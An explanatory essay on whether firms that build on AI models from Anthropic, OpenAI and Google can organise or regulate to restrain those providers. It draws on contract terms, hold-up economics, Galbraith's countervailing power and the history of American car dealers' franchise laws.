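# Can Businesses That Depend on AI Models Restrain the Companies That Provide Them?

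## Model providers, the businesses built on them, and countervailing power

A few companies train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. The largest of these model providers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Thousands of other firms, called downstream businesses, depend on that access for their products or daily work. For example, a start-up may sell lawyers a drafting tool that sends every request to an OpenAI model, and bank staff may check loan files with Anthropic's Claude. The providers set the prices, decide who may buy and for what purpose, and can change most of these terms without their customers' agreement at a few weeks' notice.

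Countervailing power is economists' term for power that builds up on one side of a market and restrains a strong buyer or seller on the other. American car dealers gained considerable power of this kind against manufacturers in the twentieth century, largely through state law. Whether AI companies' customers could do something similar depends first on what they buy and on what terms.

### From chips to users

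*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) divides the industry into four layers. Chip designers, above all Nvidia, supply the processors. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with those processors and rent out computing power. Model providers use it to train and run models. Applications, the layer most people see, use those models. An outside firm reaches a model through an application programming interface (API). The firm's software sends a request to the provider's servers and receives an answer, and the firm pays according to use. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them elsewhere.

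The AI industry is quite different from the competitive ideal that Stucke and Ezrachi sketch in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, in which every layer has many rivals and no firm works in more than one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing, offer models and own major applications. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on companies like these for computing, and these companies also hold stakes in them. So a model provider that seems all-powerful to the businesses built on it is itself a customer, and problems at its suppliers can affect those businesses. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend a customer's access if a vendor cuts off a service Anthropic needs.

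Downstream businesses come in two kinds, with different interests. An application developer builds a product for others on top of the model. The model bill may be its largest cost after salaries, and the provider may one day sell a rival product. An enterprise deployer, like the bank above, uses the model in its own work. It seldom competes with the provider and usually has other sources of income, but it may have built the model into procedures that are slow to change. Some firms are both. A legal publisher, for example, can sell an AI research tool and also have its own programmers use a model in their work.

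### The terms a provider sets

A provider sets some of its policies in contract clauses, some on web pages that the contract incorporates, and a few in software, where they take effect without anyone reading anything. The examples below come from Anthropic's terms as of late November 2026 and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026.

| Policy | How it reaches the customer | Example |
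|---|---|---|
| Price | A public price list to which the contract refers | New rates apply 30 days after posting at Anthropic, 14 days at OpenAI |
| Rate limits | The API refuses requests above a quota | Customers of OpenAI may not "violate or circumvent Usage Limits" |
| Retirement of old models | An announced date, after which requests to that model fail | If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI notifies the customer, who has five business days to choose to leave |
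| Usage rules | A policy page that forms part of the contract | Anthropic can require information "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services" |
| Regional limits | A list of supported countries, also part of the contract | See the November 2026 change below |
| Competing uses | A contract clause | Customers of Anthropic may not use its services "to build a competing product or service" |
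| Termination | Written notice | Anthropic can end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice; OpenAI has no such general right during the agreed term |
| Change of ownership | An assignment clause, or a special clause in a negotiated contract | A customer of Anthropic needs consent to transfer its contract; Anthropic does not if it sells its whole business |

Large customers negotiate their own contracts and may escape some of this. Everyone else takes the standard form, which gives the provider more power to change it than the customer. Anthropic can update its terms at any time, with effect after 30 days, while any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. Anthropic promises an email when its commercial terms, usage policy or regional policy change, but a customer that dislikes the change can only stop buying. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November,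 go further in one respect, because they override a customer's agreement where the two conflict ("the Service Terms will control"). They also oblige customers to use the API in accordance with OpenAI's technical documentation, so OpenAI can change what the contract requires by editing that documentation.

Anthropic may suspend a customer even if it has not broken the rules, for example where serving it "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Its liability to a customer is capped at the previous 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits, which would be most of the damage to an application developer. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated record of the January 2026 agreement, lists the same 12-month cap.

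Usage rules affect a customer's own users as well as the customer. Another automated record, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, covers the version in force since 12 November 2026. In fields such as medicine, credit and hiring, that version requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations before they reach the people they affect, and requires disclosure that AI took part. For violations, Anthropic may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. A business that dislikes the human-review rule has to comply or find another model, though patients and loan applicants may welcome the rule.

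Two changes that took effect in the same month show how a provider can change who may use its models by editing a policy page. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported one that Anthropic announced on 8 October. From 12 November, its usage policy would bar the use of Claude in unsupported regions, and also by any entity that is headquartered or incorporated there, or that people or organisations there control or majority-own. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is partly fair, because its earlier statement *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* had already excluded firms under majority ownership from places such as China, "regardless of where they operate". One reason it gave was that such firms could use Claude to speed up their own AI development. A German subsidiary of a Chinese group can therefore lose access because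 of who owns it, without having done anything itself.

Since 20 November, OpenAI has required intermediaries that give others direct access to its models to get its review and approval. The rule covers model routers, which pass a customer's request to any of several models, and AI gateways, which manage such traffic for a firm. An app that uses a model only inside its own features does not need approval under this rule, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) describes three conditions for approval: an intermediary must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected violations and coordinate enforcement, so that a user banned by one service cannot simply move to the next. It also points to a commercial motive, since some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price.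 OpenAI may have both safety and commercial motives. Routers help make it easy for customers to leave a provider, and OpenAI now decides which routers may offer its models.

The clauses on competition differ in scope. OpenAI and Google forbid customers to develop competing models. Anthropic's wording covers any competing product or service, and Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that, read literally, this could include a coding or legal application built on Claude if Anthropic sells one too. Anthropic clearly does not always enforce the clause this way, since it has sold Claude to makers of coding tools for years, but those customers depend on Anthropic choosing not to enforce it.

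Ownership clauses matter most to start-ups, whose investors often expect to be paid by a sale. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would end its contract with the coding tool Cursor. OpenAI used what Shah and Kalia, reporting for Reuters, describe as a limited window to cancel after a change of control.

### Size and concentration

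The most widely quoted market figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. It estimated that enterprises spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025 and that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the exact order deserves some caution.

Menlo's $37 billion total overstates spending on model access because it also includes what enterprises paid for finished applications and infrastructure. Ramzanali and Rajan nevertheless treat it as spending on model access, and Brookings applies the three companies' shares to it. An earlier Menlo count from 2025, which Ramzanali and Rajan cite in a footnote, put API spending, the part businesses pay providers for access to their models, at $8.4 billion. That spending had more than doubled in a year.

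The market is highly concentrated. Regulators commonly measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. The three leaders alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines. The buyers, by contrast, number in the thousands. About half the start-ups in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, a large start-up investment programme, were building AI applications.

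Yet the lead has changed hands since the end of 2023, when OpenAI had half the market. Some investors argue that the constant threat of a better model keeps any leader from exploiting its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that turnover at the top can amount to a "serial monopoly", in which each leader in turn exploits its lead while it lasts. Who is right depends largely on how quickly customers can switch to the new leader. A firm that can change models in a week benefits from the competition, while one that needs a year has to pay whatever its current provider charges.

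### When the supplier is also a rival

A provider that sells only model access does well when its customers do well, but one that also sells applications can gain when its customers lose users. Suppose a company pays Anthropic to use Claude in its coding tool and charges programmers a subscription. When a programmer drops the tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, Anthropic loses a model fee but gains a full subscription. This gives Anthropic a reason to make the competing tool slightly worse or more expensive. It can hold back its newest model, lower a rate limit, price the API so that Claude Code is always the better deal, or cut off the tool's access.

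According to Brookings, providers are moving into applications because they need profit and applications have better margins than model access. Their models are becoming alike, which pushes model access towards the thin margins of a commodity, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta were on course to spend an estimated $610 billion on capital projects in 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and the shares of Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell information services to those professions, fell sharply. In coding, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot held roughly equal shares and together more than 70% of the market, according to the research firm CB Insights. Investments can create the same conflict even when the provider has no competing product. OpenAI's start-up fund has put money into Harvey, a legal AI company, which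 gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups that buy the same models.

A provider that drives away a customer loses that customer's API fees, very likely to a competitor. Foreclosure is therefore profitable only if the provider's own application wins enough of the customer's users and the customer cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. Brookings concedes that in early 2026 customers usually could. Even so, Brookings and the Vanderbilt report by Ramzanali and Rajan both favour a neutrality rule, which would bar providers from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers. Both cite Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off the coding start-up Windsurf when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it.

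### Hold-up, exit and voice

A provider can take advantage of a customer that has made a relationship-specific investment, even if the two are not rivals. Economists use this term for money or effort that loses much of its value if the relationship with one supplier ends. For an AI application, it includes instructions tuned to one model's quirks, tests for that model's typical mistakes, and any customised version of the model stored on the provider's servers. Hold-up occurs when the provider uses an investment the customer has already made to force the customer to accept worse terms. Oliver Williamson developed the theory in the 1970s, as did Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, mostly to explain why manufacturers buy their suppliers instead of relying on contracts.

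An invented example shows the size of the effect. An app pays its provider $2 million a year. A rival provider offers an equally good model at the same price, but moving would cost $600,000 in engineering and testing. The app's managers plan three years ahead. If the provider raises the annual bill by some amount *x*, staying costs them an extra 3*x* over that period and leaving costs $600,000. They are better off staying as long as *x* is below $200,000, so the provider can raise its price by up to 10% without losing them. In general, leaving out interest:

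*largest safe price rise = cost of moving ÷ (annual bill × years in the plan)*

Before the app's engineers wrote a line of code the safe rise was zero, since the managers could have picked the rival for nothing.

Small changes to the example can move the ceiling. If the managers look only one year ahead, it rises to 30%. If moving takes four months and the contract gives one month's notice of a price change, the app pays the higher rate for three months even if it starts moving immediately, and the ceiling rises to about 11%. A customer with a $20 million bill and the same moving cost would leave over a 1% increase, which is one reason large buyers get better terms. If the rival also raises its price, the ceiling rises too. The app's earnings can also limit the increase. An app that earns $150,000 a year cannot absorb a $200,000 increase, so unless it can charge its own users more, the provider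 has to settle for a smaller increase or lose the customer to bankruptcy.

A model provider that is still signing up thousands of new customers a month does not want a reputation for exploiting its existing ones. This restraint weakens as growth slows, or when the provider decides it would rather serve end users itself.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to a supplier that gets worse. Exit means leaving. Voice means complaining, alone or with others, to change the supplier's conduct. Some ability to exit strengthens voice, because a supplier has more reason to heed a customer who could leave. But where exit is easy, the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones who would have complained loudest. In the example, a single app can threaten to withhold only its own fees. A hundred such apps acting together could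 threaten to withhold $200 million a year, if they could agree to act and if the law allowed it.

### Galbraith's theory and Stigler's objection

John Kenneth Galbraith, a Harvard economist, described this situation in *American Capitalism* (1952), when a few firms dominated steel, cars and tyres. He thought that strong buyers or strong suppliers of labour often restrained powerful sellers, whereas economists had long looked for that restraint among the sellers' competitors. His best-known example is the retail chain. Sears, Roebuck bought tyres from Goodyear at 29% to 40% below the going price, because it was too large a customer to lose, and then undercut other sellers of the same tyres. Unions similarly restrained the steel companies.

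Galbraith held that countervailing power tends to generate itself, because a seller's high margins give its customers a reason to organise and win a share of them. But he thought farmers and many groups of workers were too numerous and too poor to build a strong position unaided, and often needed the government's help. He saw the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected the right to form unions, as an example of such help, along with farm price supports and the minimum wage. In his view, helping weak groups gain market power had become perhaps the chief domestic task of the federal government. Application developers look more like his farmers than like a large buyer such as Sears.

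He also wrote that the mechanism fails when demand exceeds supply. A seller can then replace any buyer who makes trouble, so threatening to leave gives a buyer little leverage. Some customers of AI providers are in that position while the providers ration scarce computing through rate limits.

George Stigler attacked Galbraith's theory in *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954). He complained that Galbraith had given no good reason why power should appear on the opposite side of the market where it was needed. His more damaging objection was that even when it does appear, nothing in the theory shows that bargaining between two strong parties will remove the monopoly profit. They may just share it at their customers' expense.

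Suppose the app in the invented example organises with its peers and they force the provider to give back the $200,000. If many similar apps compete for the same users, most of that money will reach the users as lower prices, much as Sears passed on its discount to motorists. If the app has its market to itself, it keeps the money. Organised customers could therefore have real power over a provider without making the public better off. Car dealers later provided some evidence for Stigler.

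## Four views of whether customers can restrain providers

A new technology often gives its owners more bargaining power than the people who come to depend on it have. *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (Prewitt, 2025) describes three ways those people have regained some of that power. The technology may become cheap and spread, as computing did with the personal computer. Governments may limit what the owners can do, as they did with printing presses in the eighteenth century. Or people may organise, as industrial workers did in unions.

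Prewitt wrote about citizens and communities, but people disagree in similar ways about model providers' customers. Some expect organised customers to win power, some think competition already protects customers, and some want public rules. Others think providers should keep most of the freedom they have. These views overlap. Prewitt thinks none of his three routes is enough alone, and a person can believe organised customers would win power but hope they never try.

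### Organised customers can win power

A start-up that objects to a rate limit can complain to the provider, but it usually cannot afford a lobbyist or a long lawsuit, and it may fear losing access if it complains in public. An association can share the cost among hundreds of firms and speak without naming any of them. It can also ask legislators for protection that no provider would put in a contract. American car dealers organized through associations first and then gained protection through state law, and on this view AI customers could do the same.

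The Little Tech Association, a new American trade group, is the closest thing that businesses dependent on AI models have to a dealers' association. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported in July that the group had about 200 members. Its founding members and largest funders were Y Combinator, the privacy company Proton, the coding tool Replit and the reviews site Yelp. In *Harry Godfrey (Little Tech Association)*, Lawson (2026) interviewed the group's director, who by October counted more than 240 members. Lawson works for one of them, the browser company Vivaldi.

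Godfrey argues that small firms first need an organisation of their own, which they pay for themselves, because the existing groups cannot speak for them. The largest technology companies govern the big trade associations, and he says they also finance most of the groups that claim to represent start-ups. Those groups tend to keep quiet, or take the other side, when a start-up wants rules on competition. Silicon Florist's *Tired of Big Tech holding all of the power…?* reproduces a description of the Association's aims, which include open systems and standards so that "no gatekeeper decides who gets a shot".

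The Little Tech Association has so far worked mainly through government. In an August letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Association (2026) backed Adam Candeub's nomination to head the Justice Department's antitrust division. It praised him for explaining how a dominant firm can make switching harder through steps that each look harmless, and agreed with him that courts focus too narrowly on prices, when dominant digital firms take their gains in "data, defaults, mandated payment rails, and degraded quality". Coalition for App Fairness' *Coalition signs open letter to House Energy & Commerce Committee Leadership* (2026) also lists the Association among the supporters of the App Store Freedom Act, a bill that would make dominant platforms allow rival app stores. In a poll that the Association commissioned, 67% of Americans favoured strengthening antitrust law and 4% opposed it,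 though those in favour may not care enough about the issue to get legislators to act.

Lobbying for open markets is different from bargaining with a provider over prices and terms. The fullest argument for bargaining is in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025), which concerns journalists, researchers, artists and others whose work AI companies train on. Because anyone can copy information at almost no cost, competition pushes its price towards zero. A reporter selling alone therefore gets very little, even if all reporters' work together is worth a lot to an AI company.

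Vincent and colleagues want these producers to pool their rights in joint organisations, which would negotiate payment, reporting duties and limits on how AI companies use the material. They ask governments for safe harbours, meaning assurances that such organisations do not break antitrust law. They think regulation alone would fall short because AI companies have political influence, rules adapt slowly and countries find it hard to coordinate.

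The parallel with customers is imperfect, because journalists sell to AI companies and application developers buy from them. A publisher with a unique archive can withhold something the company cannot get elsewhere. Prewitt thinks a bargaining organisation without unique data will have no leverage at all. Most customers can withhold only money, except perhaps for records of how people use AI products, which Vincent and colleagues count among the information that groups could bargain over. A coding tool's record of which suggestions programmers accepted could be valuable to a provider, but the tool's maker can withhold it only if the contract allows.

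Organised customers can win only if they want enough of the same things to stay together. An investor, a privacy company, a reviews company and a coding-tool company can easily agree that markets should be open, but would find it harder to agree on what to demand first from Anthropic. They must also resist separate deals, since a provider facing a hundred angry app companies can offer the ten largest a discount. Prewitt accepts the unpleasant consequence that a bargaining organisation must sometimes overrule its own members, as unions do. The law must also let competing firms bargain together, and if it doesn't, legislators must change it.

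### Competition already restrains providers

Customers that can leave easily have less need to organise. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described a market that seemed to offer this protection. Their first draft, in September 2023, had portrayed a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, with a large lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people judge which of two models answered a request better. A simple formula converts a lead of Δ points on that leaderboard into the leader's chance of winning one comparison:

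*chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))*

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it a 55.3% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Its chance against Anthropic's model, which ranked fourth, was 57.7%. A customer choosing between models this close has little reason to pay much extra for either.

In a standard economic model named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand, two firms sell the same thing and each could supply the whole market. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls until it equals the cost of supplying one more unit. Korinek and Vipra thought the providers were close to this point. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. New firms with enough money could also enter the market, as Elon Musk's xAI did, reaching third place within 17 months of its founding.

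Their 2024 paper describes a past market, and even then they did not expect this competition to be permanent. They warned that economies of scale could concentrate the market later. They also mentioned signs that some providers were charging less than their costs, in which case prices were low partly because investors were willing to accept losses.

Others have made the same case more recently. Schwanen (2026), in *Chipping In*, a report for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, concedes that large global firms hold strong positions in advanced models but finds that competition "remains dynamic and innovation-driven". Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* goes further, arguing that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but that no such tie holds a model's customers, who can change providers with "a configuration change". If that is right, switching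 takes almost no money or effort, and a provider can safely impose almost no price increase on a customer with an equally good alternative.

Silicon Continent adds that open-weight models would limit prices even if the leading providers stopped competing with one another. Suppose an app company could run an open-weight model for $1.2 million a year, but would lose $500,000 in sales because the answers were worse. Ignoring the cost of switching, it would drop any provider that charged more than $1.7 million. A better open-weight model lowers that ceiling by reducing the lost sales. This helps explain why the Little Tech Association, which might seem to fit only the organisers' view, began by defending access to Chinese open-weight models.

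The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, names three conditions for users to benefit from AI competition in the long run: limited gatekeeping, low switching costs and no exclusionary behaviour. The alternatives must also be good enough for the customer's own task, regardless of how they rank on general leaderboards. Rivals also need spare computing power. In Bertrand's model, firms undercut each other because each can serve the customers it wins, but a provider that is already rationing access gains nothing by attracting more. Switching also does not help customers avoid terms that the leading providers share, such as the ban on using their models to develop competing ones.

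### Public rules should bind providers

People who want regulation doubt that new rivals will keep entering the market. According to Brookings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that the market is an oligopoly and attributed this to the cost of developing models. Even Apple chose to use Google's models instead of paying to build comparable ones.

Ramzanali and Rajan think that a serial monopoly, in which one dominant provider replaces another, could be riskier for application developers than an ordinary monopoly, because a short head start can quickly become lasting control when technology changes fast. For example, if a provider gives its own coding tool a new model three months before outsiders get access, some of the users it wins may never return to competing tools. Ramzanali and Rajan also suggest that the dominant provider could stop being replaced if AI models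 became better than people at improving AI models.

How much extra a temporary leader can charge customers depends on the size of its lead as well as how long it lasts. A provider whose model wins 55% of comparisons can charge little extra, since customers lose little by staying with the second best. If only the newest model can do a job, its provider can charge almost what the job is worth. Switching to each new leader can also be expensive. An app that spends $600,000 on each move would pay $1.2 million to follow two changes of leader, or 60% of a $2 million annual model bill.

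One objection to private bargaining is that customers cannot police the agreement. If Claude is slower today, the cause could be heavy demand, or the provider could have put a rival's requests at the back of the queue. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot easily observe which requests a provider serves first, and that the provider can plausibly attribute any difference to capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse. Voluntary promises have the same weakness, and Ramzanali and Rajan add that companies have little incentive to make them without political pressure. A private bargain also covers only the firms that took part in it. A discount for this year's large customers may make it harder for a start-up that enters next year and pays full price to compete.

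Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want a neutrality rule that covers price, speed and quality of service. Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net neutrality rules for internet providers in 2015, and he and Ramzanali place AI models in the same tradition as railways, telegraphs and telephones. They do not mind providers building applications, but object when a provider uses its control of the model to cut off or slow down a competitor, or studies its customers' data to copy their products.

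Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* gives a historical reason to act early. The large internet platforms used openness to grow, then closed their systems once they were large, and leaving them became harder. In 2024, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman had raised a broader concern about concentration among model providers. Ramzanali and Rajan quote their list of its possible effects, which includes extractive prices, poor service and discrimination, and count the two professors among those who have discussed or called for neutrality requirements.

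A neutrality rule would deal with only part of that list. A provider that raised its price by 10% for every customer would treat them all alike and still take advantage of those that could not afford to move. Neutrality is therefore enough only if discrimination is the main danger and competition or some other rule restrains the general level of prices. Regulators must also be able to see what a provider's servers do and judge which differences in treatment are reasonable. Finally, a legislature must pass the rule despite the providers' influence, and Vincent and colleagues expect regulation to fail at this step. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already forbids certain large platforms to favour their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

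### Providers need discretion

Every provider has to turn some customers away, because its computing power is limited and some would-be customers are criminals. It may learn that an account is helping people write malware but be unable to prove it in court, and explaining publicly how it found out would help the next offender. Defenders of discretion think a provider that had to justify each refusal would act too late. Ramzanali and Rajan themselves accept that providers may refuse criminals and slow down spammers, so the disagreement is over who decides the doubtful cases.

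When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, Windsurf's expected buyer. Ramzanali and Rajan quote both statements, which appeal to the right to choose whom to supply when supply is short, a right most businesses take for granted.

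In August 2026, OpenAI explained more fully why it would stop supplying Cursor after SpaceX acquired Cursor. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI, another part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI usually gives large customers custom contracts, which it uses to check compliance and safety, so it has to trust those customers. It also cited "a new level of accountability" for the use of its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most their contract provided for, but withheld future models in the meantime.

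These explanations seem reasonable, but each company also had a commercial motive. Anthropic sold a coding tool that competed with Windsurf, while OpenAI has its own coding tool, Codex, and competes with SpaceX in developing models. Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's account because Musk testified in public, but they cannot check how short of capacity Anthropic was. Ramzanali and Rajan say a neutrality rule would have stopped Anthropic from dropping Windsurf. It is less clear whether the rule would have stopped OpenAI, because the exceptions they propose cover unlawful activity and security risks but do not mention a parent company's record of broken contracts.

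The other argument for discretion is that the public might gain little from restraining it. Organised customers may keep what they win instead of passing it on, which was Stigler's objection to Galbraith. They may also use it against newcomers. If a provider needed a reason that a court would accept before dropping an established app, it would be slower to drop a bad one, and in a shortage it would have less capacity for a better app that arrived later. The economists Francine Lafontaine and Fiona Scott Morton made a similar argument about car dealers in 2010, saying that state laws had made it expensive for manufacturers to close dealerships they no longer needed.

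The case for discretion depends on providers mostly using it for the reasons they give. Something else, probably competition, must punish them when they do not, or customers would have to rely on their goodwill. The case also requires customers to keep most of their gains instead of passing them on to their users.

### Five questions that divide them

1. Can customers leave? If changing models really is a configuration change, competition does most of the work, and neither an association nor a regulator has much to add. If it takes months, or if no other model can do the job, customers need some other protection.

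2. Can they organise? Sharing the cost of a lobbyist is fairly easy. Refusing a private discount for the sake of other firms, some of them direct competitors, is much harder, and a customer has little reason to try if it can get most of the benefit without joining.

3. Do they need a statute? Organisers may want a law that protects joint bargaining or limits terminations, after which customers would fight their own battles. Supporters of neutrality want a regulator or a court to settle such disputes under a general rule. Those who trust competition see little need for either.

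4. Does the public gain? That depends on whether customers pass their savings on to their own users, and on whether they use their new influence to keep out better competitors.

5. Would customers press for safety or against it? Vincent and colleagues urge AI safety advocates to support collective bargaining by information producers, because it would spread power more widely. Customers may have different priorities. The Little Tech Association campaigned against a ban on Chinese open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI wanted curbs on security grounds, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. A hospital that answers for a model's mistakes has reason to ask for more testing, but an app that loses a sale whenever the model refuses a request has reason to ask for fewer refusals.

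## How American car dealers gained legal protection from manufacturers

American car dealers are the clearest case of small firms that organised against the few large suppliers they depended on and won, though it took them roughly four decades. They tried lawsuits, associations and an act of Congress, and each disappointment shaped what they asked for next. State legislatures finally gave them most of what they wanted.

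### The dealer's contract before the war

In the industry's first years, manufacturers sold cars directly to the public. Buyers wanted services that a distant factory could not provide, and sales outlets tied up a lot of capital, so manufacturers began selling to independent dealers. *The Judicial Treatment of the Automobile Dealer Franchise Act* (Martin, 1963) describes how the contracts between manufacturers and dealers became one-sided. At first, most courts let a judge or jury decide whether a manufacturer had good cause to end a dealership. Manufacturers then rewrote their contracts so that they could end dealerships at will. Some courts refused to enforce these contracts, reasoning that an agreement one side can drop whenever it likes binds neither side. By the 1940s, most courts enforced them and let manufacturers end dealerships without paying anything.

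A dealer's building, tools and stock were worth much less without the franchise. In 1956 a House committee put the average dealer's investment at about $118,000. If closing would have destroyed half of that, a dealer would have accepted losses of up to $59,000 to stay open, even without counting future profits. Manufacturers exploited this dependence mainly by making dealers take cars they had not asked for.

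In April 1938, Congress directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal competition agency, to investigate. The FTC sent forms to about 5,600 dealers, questioned about 400 in person and reported in June 1939. It found that manufacturers pressed dealers to take more cars and parts than they wanted, especially near the end of the model year. The larger manufacturers usually insisted that a dealer sell no other make, and manufacturers in general expected to audit dealers' accounts. A dealer who refused could lose the franchise at short notice. On average, dealers made all their operating profit on parts, accessories and repairs, which were only 15% of their business, and none on new cars.

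In 1938, General Motors sold 44.8% of new cars, Chrysler just under 25% and Ford 20.5%, or about 90% together. The squares of these shares add up to about 3,050, compared with 2,770 for the three leading AI model providers today, so the dealers' suppliers were slightly more concentrated. The FTC also found strong competition among the manufacturers, but this did little for dealers, because manufacturers competed largely for volume, and forcing cars on dealers was one way to get it. A dealer who left Ford for Chevrolet could expect similar demands there. The parallel with AI is loose here, because a model provider that wants more volume has to attract customers and cannot bill them for requests they never sent.

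The FTC also criticised dealers. A large proportion of the local dealer associations it studied were trying to limit competition among their members by agreement. Stigler's worry that organised firms would gain at their customers' expense therefore applied to dealers even before they had won anything from manufacturers.

### Organising, and the first state laws

Dealers had a national organisation long before they had legal protection. In 1917, thirty of them went to Washington to oppose a 5% luxury tax on cars and got it reduced to 3%. That summer they helped found the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA). It almost closed in 1932, and in February 1933 it had 2,200 members, most of them behind with their dues. By the end of 1934 it had 30,000, when the country had about 35,000 to 42,000 dealers. Membership grew because, under the New Deal, the federal government wanted each industry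 to write a code of fair competition, and dealers needed someone to write theirs. This fits Galbraith's view that scattered small firms seldom organise well without the government's help. NADA also sold things that dealers wanted regardless of their politics, such as a guide to used-car values, which it first mailed to subscribers in December 1933.

Time reported that the association lobbied for the inquiry that Congress ordered in 1938. The Justice Department had earlier brought antitrust charges in Milwaukee accusing the large carmakers of coercing dealers, but the judge dismissed the case when he heard that the department was trying to arrange a settlement at the same time.

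States were passing laws to protect dealers by 1937, according to the trade magazine New Jersey Auto Retailer. Many of these laws required manufacturers to hold a yearly licence to do business in the state, which the state could refuse if a manufacturer had ended a dealership without just cause. Wisconsin's law, as published by the state legislature, also covers manufacturers that coerce a dealer into accepting cars the dealer did not order, or that threaten to cancel a franchise to make a dealer comply with their demands.

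Most of the early state laws did little to protect dealers. Martin notes that courts struck down the laws of Arkansas, Colorado and Virginia, and had allowed dealers themselves to sue under only two, Minnesota's and Wisconsin's. Most of the laws restricted termination during a contract but did not mention a refusal to renew it. General Motors replaced its five-year contract with a one-year contract, and could then get rid of a dealer by waiting a few months for the contract to expire.

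The 1939 FTC report did not lead to a federal law either. Martin suggests dealers may have held back because they feared the government would regulate the whole industry, including dealers.

### The 1956 Act

Dealers forgot many of their grievances after the war, when customers waited up to two years for a new car and a franchise was extremely valuable. The shortage ended in the early 1950s, and manufacturers again produced more cars than the public would buy. NADA's president complained in 1952 that dealers had to sell the surplus at almost no profit or at a loss. A Senate committee held hearings in 1955 and a House committee in 1956, and Congress concluded that the conditions described in 1939 still existed.

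Many dealers were afraid to be seen opposing the manufacturers. According to New Jersey Auto Retailer, some dealers let manufacturers persuade them to oppose the bill because they feared reprisals. A national association could speak for dealers without exposing any one of them.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 1026* (1956), usually called the Automobile Dealers' Day in Court Act, was meant "to balance the power now heavily weighted in favor of automobile manufacturers", a purpose in line with Galbraith's thinking. A dealer can sue in federal court, within three years, if a manufacturer fails to act in good faith in carrying out, ending or refusing to renew a franchise. A dealer who wins recovers damages and the cost of the suit. By covering renewal, the Act closed the gap that General Motors had used. It also leaves state laws in force unless they directly conflict with it, a clause that later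 mattered more than the right to sue.

The Act defines good faith as the duty of manufacturer and dealer to treat each other in a "fair and equitable" way, "so as to guarantee" each freedom from coercion, intimidation or threats of either by the other. Recommending, urging, persuading and arguing do not count as bad faith.

### How the courts narrowed it

The dealers' prospects depended on the meaning of the words "so as" in the Act. *Trade Regulation* (Chaifetz, 1967), a review of the Act's first ten years, describes two readings. Dealers argued that coercion was just one example of the unfair treatment they could sue over, while manufacturers argued that the Act covered no other kind.

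Dealers argued that Congress must have meant "bad faith" to cover more than coercion. The Act lets a manufacturer defend itself by showing that the dealer acted in bad faith, and they reasoned that this defence would be almost useless if bad faith meant only coercion, since hardly any dealer could coerce General Motors. Manufacturers relied on the House debate, where the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked by a congressman, had confirmed that "fair and equitable" would be limited to coercion and intimidation. When Chaifetz wrote, no court had accepted the dealers' reading, so a manufacturer could treat a dealer unfairly without breaking the Act, as long as it did not coerce or intimidate.

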